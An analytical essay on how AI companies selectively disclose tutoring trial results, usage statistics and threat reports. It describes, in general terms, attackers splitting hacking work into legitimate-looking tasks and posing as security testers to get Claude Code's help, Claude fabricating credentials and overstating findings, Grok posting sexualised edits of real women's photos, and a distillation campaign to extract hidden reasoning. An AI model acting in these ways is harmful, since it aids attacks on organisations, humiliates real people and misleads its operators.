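| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8, aged 13 or over | Students in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in mathematics, at 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
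| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Assigned at random | Classrooms | Grades within each school | Instructors |
| Use of the AI | In pairs, during half of mathematics lessons | Available during daily remedial sessions | Optional |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial sessions, with other mathematics software in 14 of the 18 schools | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
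| Measure | Mathematics test by an outside firm | The district's standard mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Result, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

The Maryland result is hard to explain because few students used the assistant. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that about 15% chose to. If the whole loss had fallen on those students, each would have dropped by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A drop that large isn't believable for a chatbot that many of them opened only once. Either the assistant affected students who never used it, perhaps by changing how their instructors taught, or the two groups differed in some other way.

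In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the assistant rarely acted as a tutor. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on. Academics also choose which numbers to put in an abstract. Liu and colleagues' October abstract gave only the 0.37 figure for grades. A newer version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds the estimate for all courses, a loss of 0.29 that is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

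### What the differences show about selection

The three trials differed in too many other ways to show that the company got a good result because it was a company. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, especially in rural areas, so a tutor that works reasonably well may add more there than in Tennessee. Students in Google's trial used Gemini in pairs with a teacher supervising, while most Maryland students ignored the assistant. In Tennessee, many students in the comparison group had practice software of their own.

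The results of the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee may be consistent. Google's confidence interval includes the whole range of Tennessee's yearly gains, as well as 0.14, the effect that Oreopoulos and Low calculate for a student who took part for a full year. Only Maryland's result falls clearly outside the interval.

Who runs a trial also doesn't predict its result very well. Maryland tested its own product, published a bad result and held back the wider release. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found gains about as large as Google's in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, which was not run by an AI company. They studied 7,200 students and let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when classes were weighted equally and by 0.32 when students were.

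Companies could still be selective, either by testing a tool where they expect it to do well or by publishing only the trials that succeed. If a company ran ten trials of a tutor that had no effect, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant gain. An earlier Google trial with Eedi Labs, in which human tutors reviewed the AI's replies, also had a positive result, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Readers can't tell from two published successes how many trials a company has run. Google describes the Sierra Leone report as the first in a series and has promised to publish the later trials as they finish. If it registers all of them beforehand, readers will be able to count any that go unpublished.

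A company can also select from research it had no part in. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan stresses that Khan Academy, which Khan founded and runs, neither designed nor ran the Tennessee trial. Khan then chooses to "anchor on" 0.14, roughly twice the average yearly gain, and explains that this is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. But a school buying the program for all its struggling students should expect a gain closer to the average, since some of them will leave the sessions partway through.

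Liu tried to prevent this kind of selective reading by asking for the Maryland study to come out alongside a more favourable one, because AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the other study, which followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study did not assign students at random, so the keener ones may simply have practised more.

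## What usage studies leave out, according to independent researchers

Outsiders can run their own trial of an AI tutor, as the teams in Tennessee and Maryland did, but they can't repeat a company's usage study because the conversations are stored on the company's computers.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, pointed out in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that AI companies let researchers test products for possible harmful uses but gave them no information about how people used those products. It called this the "use case information gap". Without that information, a government can't tell which harms are common and which are only possible, so it doesn't know where to spend a limited budget. It also can't investigate a harm that nobody outside the company has noticed.

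The companies have published a good deal since then, but researchers now object that the companies decide what everyone else gets to see. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, added that "no single company report tells the whole story". Even if every figure in a usage study were correct, the study would still describe only one company's users, sorted into categories the company chose.

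### The AI Observatory

Reuel and Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that opened in August 2026 and pools conversations gathered outside the AI companies. Their team combined seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. They contain 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The team then applied the filter from Anthropic's first Economic Index, which kept a conversation only if it might involve an occupational task. The filter removed about 48% of the Observatory's sample. Sexual content appeared in 16.7% of the conversations it removed and 2.4% of those it kept, harassment and hate in 27.5% and 5.66%, and health and relationships in 44.2% and 31.2%.

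The lower figure in each pair must be the share among the conversations the filter kept, not the share in the whole sample, because 16.7% of the removed 48% is already 8% of the whole sample, well above 2.4%. Combining the kept and removed conversations gives each subject's share of the whole sample and how much of that subject the filter removed.

| Subject | Share of removed conversations | Share of kept conversations | Share of whole sample (calculated) | Portion of the subject that the filter removed (calculated) |
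|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 87% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% | 16.1% | 82% |
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

A filter that dropped conversations at random would have removed 48% of those on each subject. Anthropic's filter removed a fairly similar share of conversations about health and relationships, probably because many people do paid work on those subjects and the filter's question about occupational tasks was permissive. It removed nearly all of the sexual content. Anthropic need not have intended this, since few occupations involve writing erotica and a question about occupational tasks will mostly exclude it.

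The figure for harassment and hate needs more caution than the others, because it would be surprising if people were abusing someone in one out of six conversations. A label like this can also cover an insult in a short story or a user testing whether a model will refuse, and the share depends heavily on which of these count.

Anthropic can fairly defend the filter because it presented the first Economic Index as a study of work, and the title of the paper by Handa and colleagues asks which economic tasks people perform with AI. A study of work can leave out other uses, such as bedtime stories, without concealing them. But it is a problem when someone quotes the results as a description of how people use Claude in general.

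Anthropic has also reported personal use since January 2026, and its figure for use unrelated to work is close to its critics' figure. In its data for November 2025, personal use and coursework together made up 54% of conversations on Claude.ai, slightly more than the share the filter removed from the Observatory's sample.

OpenAI never applied a work filter to its main study, and it has reported an even larger share of use outside work. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work made up 32.2% of requests on OpenAI's consumer plans in the company's latest data, down from 51.6%, so about two thirds of requests were for other purposes. It is now wrong to say that either company conceals personal use.

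The Observatory's result still matters for the kinds of personal use the companies describe. Anthropic's June edition covers recipes, sleep and tax returns, and OpenAI has published shares for tutoring, health advice and creative writing. The companies have published much less about how often people ask for sexual content or write something hateful.

### Sexual content

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, found that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic "lack any mention of erotic or pornographic content". It contrasts these reports with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and argues that the companies leave some of what users do "unspoken and unaccounted for, at least to the public".

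In 2025, Anthropic studied how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship, and reported that romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations. But it excluded conversations in which people were writing stories or fictional dialogue, because it considered them to be using Claude as a writing tool, so a request for an erotic short story would not have counted. OpenAI reported in its main study that games and role play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, but did not report how much of either was sexual.

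The gap between less than 0.1% on Claude.ai and about 9% in the Observatory's sample is too large to be easily explained by differences in definition alone. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual roleplay, and people who want it will go to a model that cooperates. The Observatory's sample also includes anonymous users of free chatbots, who may ask for things they wouldn't type into an account with their name on it. Its 9% is therefore a poor estimate for Claude, and it may be a poor one for ChatGPT too. OpenAI could settle the question for ChatGPT by reporting the share as one more row in a table.

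A company could report the share of conversations that involve a subject such as erotic stories without compromising privacy, because the figure would be one more total of the kind that OpenAI calls "patterns, not people". It may still have legitimate reasons to leave the figure out. Its classifiers may be unreliable on the subject, or it may think that readers would misinterpret the number. But if a company has no category for erotic stories, its software will most likely count them as creative writing, and readers who see that label in the results will picture poems and birthday speeches.

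OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to models from many developers, so it sees use that no single developer sees. Its data show what developers' own usage reports might leave out. *State of AI* (2026), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, studied 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It found that roleplay took up about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. About 15% of the roleplay tokens were classified as adult content. Programming dominated the rest of the traffic.

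OpenRouter has less at stake in publishing these figures, since it owns none of the models and an unflattering number about one of them does it little harm. Its data has its own biases, though. The study calls the data "a representative cross-section" of how developers and users call on models, which is hard to accept. People come to OpenRouter to switch between models, and some come because the best-known chatbots refuse what they want. Counting tokens also gives great weight to long sessions. A 300-message roleplay can use more tokens than a hundred people each asking a short question.

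OpenRouter's 52% figure for roleplay is consistent with OpenAI's 0.4%, because the two studies measured different kinds of use. OpenRouter's figure is a share of tokens on open-weight models, among customers who sought out those models, while OpenAI's is a share of messages on the world's most popular chatbot. Together they suggest that roleplay is rare among ordinary chatbot users and very common in one part of the market, which no usage study by OpenAI or Anthropic would have shown.

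### How good the outside data are

The companies' defenders can answer that the outside datasets are small, old and skewed. These are separate objections and they aren't equally strong.

Sample size matters least for common subjects. With 24,521 conversations, chance alone would move an estimate of 9% by only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because conversations by the same person resemble each other. But even if each of the 5,000 users counted only once, the margin would be about 0.8 points, which is far too small to explain a difference between 9% and 0.1%.

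Measuring rare behaviour requires a large sample. Anthropic estimated that 0.002% of American conversations broke its election rules. At that rate, the Observatory's whole sample would contain about half of one such conversation. Outside datasets of this size can show that the companies skip a common subject, but they can't measure the serious and unusual misuse that the companies describe in threat reports.

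WildChat's age is a stronger objection. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), one of many studies that rely on WildChat, gives the dates of its 1,039,785 transcripts as April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024. The users were mostly talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Habits have also changed, and the sharp rise in non-work use that Chatterji and colleagues found came after those transcripts ended. A later release of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations and includes newer models such as OpenAI's o1, but it is already behind current use.

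The skew is the most serious of the three, and it comes from how researchers find people willing to share. *WildChat* collected conversations through free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers exchange machine learning models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* repeats the WildChat researchers' guess that their users were more technical and more "online" than average. Users also knew they were sharing their conversations, which may have kept some from typing anything personal.

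*ShareChat* (2025) tries to avoid that last problem by using 142,808 conversations that people had already made public through the sharing links of several chatbots, so the users weren't thinking about researchers as they typed. But people only share conversations they are willing to let others read, which probably excludes most questions about a rash or a divorce.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how much public datasets of chatbot conversations differ. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, deleted giveaways such as the placeholders that hide names, and masked everything the chatbot had written. They then trained a simple classifier to guess from the user's words which dataset a conversation came from. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. It could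 even tell the two releases of WildChat apart 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Most of the difference between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M lay in something the Observatory's categories didn't capture. Suh and Chang tested whether topics explained the difference by using those categories to pick subsets of the two datasets with the same mix of topics, purposes and follow-up requests, and with conversations of similar length. Accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 74.9%.

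Adjusting a public dataset until its topics match the shares that a company publishes may not make it a reliable stand-in for the company's logs, because it would still contain different people asking in different ways. Suh and Chang add that their method can't determine which dataset, if any, is representative.

When a team pools several datasets, the result depends on how much each one contributes, which affects how to read the Observatory's percentages. Suppose sexual content appears in 20% of conversations in one dataset and 2% in another. If both contribute the same number of conversations, the pooled figure is 11%. If the second contributes three times as many as the first, it is 6.5%. Neither figure measures how common sexual content is in the general public's conversations.

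This makes the Observatory's estimates of AI use in general much less certain than its finding about Anthropic's filter, which remains quite solid. Filtering with a question about occupational tasks will remove most sexual content, whether that content makes up 9% of use or 1%.

Independent researchers also leave things out. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* starts with 478,498 English transcripts from WildChat and drops those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable before sampling 100,000. The paper studies how chatbots fail people who are trying to get something done, and attempts to trick the model would have got in the way. Anthropic can defend its work filter in much the same way. But WildChat is public, so another team can put the explicit conversations back and see what changes.

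### Newer and larger datasets

Two recent projects weaken the objection that independent researchers' data are small and old. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults from July 2025 to June 2026, about three times as many as OpenAI's main study. A language model assigns each conversation to one of 28 subjects.

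Health was the most common topic, at about one conversation in ten, as it was in Microsoft's study of Copilot on phones. Work questions peaked mid-morning at about one conversation in nine, and health questions at 5 and 6 a.m. at about one in eight.

The panel's figures differ greatly from the Observatory's, where health and relationships made up about 37% of the whole sample. The Observatory's category is broader, Rutgers counts a conversation only under its main subject, and the two studies cover different people. Researchers would need a common set of labels to find out how much each of these differences matters.

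The same problem stops the Rutgers panel from confirming OpenAI's numbers directly. Work never makes up more than about one in nine of the panel's conversations, while OpenAI puts it at 32.2% of requests. This difference is no reason to suspect either source, because the two schemes can classify the same conversation differently. A nurse who asks ChatGPT about a drug interaction during a shift is counted under health in one and work in the other. Rutgers University could run a classifier like OpenAI's on the panel's conversations, as researchers have already done with WildChat, and compare the results. Reuel's objection that no independent source exists was reasonable in August 2026, but since October the panel could provide much of the independent check, at least for ChatGPT in the United States.

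The panel is also skewed, because everyone in it agreed to share a year of conversations. People who use ChatGPT to help them carry on an affair or commit fraud presumably declined.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studies a smaller group in more depth. Its 300 participants requested their full ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donated them, which produced about 138,000 conversations reaching to January 2026. That is 460 per person, compared with about five per person in the Observatory. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, against 1.7 and 2.6 in two comparison datasets. Collections built from a free website mostly capture people who drop in with a question, and miss the long conversations that someone returns to over days. If people confide in a chatbot more as they get used to it, those collections will understate how personal its use becomes.

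### Other ways of checking the companies

Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, describes a working paper in which Bick and other economists compared workers' survey answers about using AI at work with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. Some of the correlations were as low as 0.10, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two sources ranked tasks identically and 0 would mean no relationship.

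The widest gap was in directing an organisation's operations, an activity that covers 43% of workers but for which the logs recorded no AI use. This may be partly because OpenAI leaves company accounts out of its usage studies, and managers may well use those accounts. Differences in labelling may explain more of the gap. If a manager asks for help with an email about next week's shifts, a classifier would label the request as writing, while the manager might report it in a survey as part of running a department.

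Voss's headline calls the survey answers "actual tasks", which overstates their accuracy, because surveys have errors too. A correlation near zero shows that at least one of the two sources is a poor guide to which tasks people do with AI, but not which one. For anyone planning a training programme from usage studies alone, this matters more than the missing sexual content, because the companies offer these studies as evidence about work.

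The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses a third source, website visit estimates from the firm Similarweb, to compare chatbot use across countries and groups of people. These estimates don't require the AI companies' cooperation, and they cover all of the companies at once. They can show whether young people in a country visit ChatGPT more than older people do, but not what anyone typed.

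Researchers can also check the companies' studies against each other. David Deming, an economist who helped write OpenAI's main study, compared the published research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that "the studies agree far more than they differ". Deming discloses having friends at all three companies and says that no AI lab has ever paid for the work. The agreement is some evidence that the studies are accurate, because the three companies are rivals, they use different methods, and an invented figure from one of them would probably stand out.

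But the three studies can agree only on what they all measured. If none of them reports how often people ask for sexual content, their results will not conflict on it. They could also agree because they share a mistake, since all three use a language model to label conversations, and OpenAI and Google both leave out large parts of business use.

### Companies that publish little or nothing

Researchers could test Anthropic's filter because Anthropic had published the question it used for filtering. Publishing no usage study is also selective disclosure, in its most complete form. Developers that publish none never face such criticism, although their readers know less.

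The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose. In the 2025 edition the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The areas where companies disclosed least included training data, computing power, and the use and impact of models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

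The average fell partly because the test got harder. The 2025 edition added questions about usage data and assessed several companies for the first time. Longpre also worked on both the index and the Observatory, so their judgements aren't entirely independent. A disclosure score also doesn't measure whether the disclosures are balanced, so a company can earn credit for a usage study that leaves out awkward findings.

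xAI's low score took on practical importance within weeks. At the end of December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results in public. xAI had the logs and could have counted the images, but the estimates that the public relied on came from outside.

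The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million (65%) of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times examined 4.4 million images from nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) were sexualised images of women.

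The two estimates differ by more than a million images, mainly because the campaign group also counted men and children and used a broader definition. The estimate for children is the least certain because it rests on only about 100 sampled images. Still, either estimate was enough to show regulators that this was happening on a mass scale.

Outsiders could make these estimates only because Grok was posting on a public website, where they could count all its images as well as the harmful ones. Neither estimate includes any images people made privately in Grok's own app.

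## Threat reports as public warning and as advertising

Most abuse of chatbots is hidden from the public, unlike the images Grok produced. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a fraud or write malware, the public usually hears about it only if the developer publishes the case.

### How a company makes a threat report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) follows one case through most of the stages. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. The group split its work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and claimed to be testing defences for security firms. Its pattern of activity over time eventually revealed what it was doing. A company can't ban everyone who sends such requests, because real security testers send them too.

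Investigators spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended, using Claude to help analyse the data. They banned accounts as they found them, notified the authorities, and told affected organisations where they thought it appropriate. They concluded that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, and they confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic also had to decide who was responsible, a judgement known as attribution. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, explained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* why the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took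 weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The hours alone would equally fit an office in Singapore or Manila, so the attribution depends on several clues together. Klein added that some of the evidence had to stay private.

OpenAI's investigators sometimes have more direct evidence, because the people they investigate also use ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports about their goals and how to stop Facebook from shutting down their fake accounts. Investigators can also find evidence outside the logs. For OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they traced AI-generated social media posts to a website that was full of copied academic work and promoted a supposed expert community in Israel.

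Banning accounts does not necessarily end an operation, since the same people can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. A company that writes that it has "disrupted" an operation can confirm only what happened on its own service.

The company then chooses which cases to publish, and readers never see the ones it investigated but left out. Reports sometimes come out months later, as when Anthropic published its espionage report about two months after detecting the activity.

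### The four series

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. Most of the early ones covered several cases, but since June 2026 each has covered only one or two operations. The August report was about the Russian campaign. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, was about people trying to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, covered one Russian and one Iranian case.

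Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. In the November report, it said it planned to release such reports regularly, but the next one, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came ten months later, in September.

Google's threat intelligence group publishes a series that covers the abuse of Gemini and other companies' AI tools. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google, 2025), published in November, updated an analysis from January. More editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. The May edition (Google, 2026) drew on Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins. Google can therefore learn about an attack from the victim as well as from its own logs, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't do so easily. The latest edition (Google, 2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups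 of AI agents that act on their own.

Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report is broader and mainly about computer security. *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026) introduced the 2026 edition on October 1. That edition (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026, with one chapter on AI and others on the threat landscape, cybercrime and resilience. Readers should not expect a survey of how people abuse Copilot.

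### Two reports from 2026

OpenAI's June report and Anthropic's September report differ greatly in scope.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm areas | Covert influence operations | Cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, distillation |
| Period | Not stated; some of the activity dates from late 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
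| Number of cases | Two groups of accounts, with no count of the accounts | No total in the introduction |
| Stated reason for selection | Chinese operators were testing messages against American AI infrastructure | The "most notable and novel" activity |
| What AI added | Comments, images, edited work reports, and code for managing accounts | Speed, scale and depth, which Anthropic calls uplift |
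| Evidence that outsiders can follow up | Screenshots of posts, hashtags, links to earlier reports | In the cyber cases, names of malware, operators' aliases and a section for technical indicators |

The first group of accounts in OpenAI's report produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for Americans' higher electricity bills. The second criticised American tariffs and technology policy, attacked Israel and spread antisemitic claims. OpenAI found that neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement. It placed the second in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means that a campaign stayed on one platform and did not reach beyond its own accounts.

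OpenAI doesn't claim that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. It reported them because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions. That is a reasonable use of a threat report, since a more effective operation may follow a failed one. But OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans who object to them are sincere. The operators themselves borrowed from a legitimate regional newspaper. OpenAI accepts that the debate is legitimate, but doesn't discuss whether data centres raise electricity prices. The report could easily make readers more suspicious of data centres' critics, although it contains no evidence against their argument.

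Part of the report is about OpenAI's reputation rather than misuse of ChatGPT. It describes accounts on X that claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI calls "entirely false". None of the accounts appeared to have posted text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them with the second campaign because they reposted the campaign's material and accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours. The connection may well be right.

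The report also includes requests that ChatGPT turned down. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and offered only general advice about data storage when someone wanted a system for monitoring public opinion. Readers can't tell from these two examples how often ChatGPT refused. A count of how many of the operators' requests it refused and how many it fulfilled would have been more useful.

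OpenAI's later reports separate the AI's contribution from the rest more clearly. The August report lists AI activity and non-AI activity in separate sections. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that, according to the October report, much of the material from a fake research centre appeared to be original work. The Russian operators had recruited local researchers, who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

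Anthropic's September report covers much more serious harm. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) highlights an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to help target American naval forces. The cyber cases include a group of Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, and criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it.

Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse". Even if it had published 100 cases with 100 accounts in each, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. The cases can show how severe misuse gets, but not what most of the other banned users were doing.

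Anthropic also tries to measure uplift, which it defines as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This is the right question, but answering it requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI. In the Russian case, Anthropic describes software that automatically altered the group's malware whenever security products detected it. This probably saved the group time, but Anthropic gives no figure for how long the same work took before. It also links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that was already capable without Claude. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, then says that attackers can now outpace them "at least in theory".

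One trend in the report is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian spies and ShinyHunters are weak evidence for this, since both had a record of serious attacks. A better example is the activist hacker, also mentioned by Anthropic, who used stolen access keys to run a campaign against several victims. To support the general claim, Anthropic would need to show that people with little skill now succeed more often, which a set of notable cases can't do.

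Anthropic adds that it found no misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. It credits safeguards for the absence of malicious cyber activity. That may be right, but the number of cases would also depend on how many people had access to each model and for how long. The statement reassures customers, but without those figures they have little basis for judging how much the safeguards helped.

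### Why companies publish some details and withhold others

Anthropic says it publishes threat reports because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It also hopes that other developers will recognise the same patterns on their own platforms. This can matter a great deal when an operator uses several companies' products. For example, a social media platform might see a batch of fake accounts, while OpenAI sees the operators' reports explaining what the accounts are for.

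The companies' strongest argument is that silence would be easier. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, points out that security companies seldom discuss attacks on themselves and often reveal their own breaches only when they have to. AI companies are volunteering evidence that nobody else has. If people ridicule every report, a company might reasonably decide to ban abusive accounts without telling anyone.

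Attackers read threat reports too. If Anthropic published the prompts that got Claude to help, other people could try them, and if it explained exactly what had triggered detection, attackers could avoid triggering it.

This is a good reason to withhold some details, but it applies less to others. Knowing how many accounts OpenAI banned in June, or how many days it took to notice them, wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. A company could publish such figures and still protect its detection methods, although very precise times might help attackers work out what gave them away.

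### The dispute over the 2025 espionage report

Most of these arguments came up in November 2025, when Anthropic published its report on the espionage case. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Security researchers first objected that Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces that an attack leaves behind, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their malware. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that others can search their own systems for signs of the same group. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable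 intelligence, there's nothing in the report".

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected harsher reactions. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another security specialist, djnn, complained that readers could verify very little of it. The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published the month before, which did include indicators and described a group that probably used AI. OpenAI's October 2025 report had matched the behaviour it found to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

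Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. A small company without such an agreement still can't check its own network for those indicators.

The risk of teaching attackers is a weak reason to keep indicators private, because a server's address doesn't teach anyone how to hack. Publishing it would show the group which of its servers investigators had found, but the group could already tell from the bans that Anthropic had detected it. The risk is a stronger reason to withhold what Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted published. She credited Anthropic for coming forward but asked for prompts, code samples and failures. Some prompts would have been risky to publish, but a fuller account of the failures would mostly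 have helped defenders.

Anthropic had disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The report also identifies points where a person had to approve the next step, but doesn't give the number of times people stepped in.

The 80 to 90% estimate is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't define a unit of work. The company based the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. If the human's shortest time went with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the human share of the time was about 3 to 5%, less than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic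 gives for human effort. Counting requests instead of time might give a different share.

The estimate also leaves out the work that came before the attack. Klein told CyberScoop that people had to build the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was "the hardest part of this entire system". The human share of the whole project must therefore have been larger than that of the tactical work. Klein also estimated that such an operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. That figure is easier to understand than the percentage, but readers can't check either one.

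On November 26, 13 days after the report came out, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, repeated the 80 to 90% figure at the hearing in December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the security training organisation SANS, says the hearing concerned "something that actually happened". But the account Congress heard came from Anthropic itself, so the hearing doesn't independently confirm it.

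Later evidence makes the account more plausible. Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (August 2026) reported that researchers at Hunt had found both tools at the centre of an espionage campaign linked to China. The researchers didn't have to rely on Anthropic, because the hackers had left open a directory containing operators' logs and victims' source code. The finding doesn't link that campaign to the group from 2025, and the original case still seems to have no independent public confirmation.

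The discovery also weakens one reason for doubting it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, had found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Hunt's researchers found a group using an American and a Chinese model in the same campaign, which suggests that hackers may use whichever models work.

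Anthropic's 2026 report answers some of the criticism. For the Russian case, it names the malware and one operator's alias, has a section for indicators of compromise, and points to a Microsoft report from July on the same method of theft. Outsiders can compare the two companies' accounts, which they couldn't do with the 2025 case. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first detected the Russian group or how long the group had been using Claude by then. OpenAI's June report has no comparable list, although researchers can start from its screenshots and hashtags.

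### The charge of marketing

Forrester concludes that the reports are useful but are also advertising: "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Companies hesitate to buy AI because they don't trust it, and a threat report presents the developer as having noticed abuse, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Forrester still warns security teams against dismissing the reports, because cynicism can leave those teams unprepared.

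The commercial connection is easiest to see at Google, which published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on the same day as its November 2026 threat report. According to its description, the post explains how attackers are becoming autonomous and "how Google AI Threat Defense uses Gemini to defend against them". Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, had reported a similar warning from Google in September. The warnings may be correct, but Google sells both AI models that attackers can misuse and protection against attackers who use AI.

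Anthropic uses its espionage report to explain why a company should continue to release models that people can misuse in this way. It argues that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and says its own investigators used Claude extensively. The argument is reasonable, since defenders do need to analyse huge amounts of data, but it also presents a case in which Claude helped spies as a reason to buy Claude.

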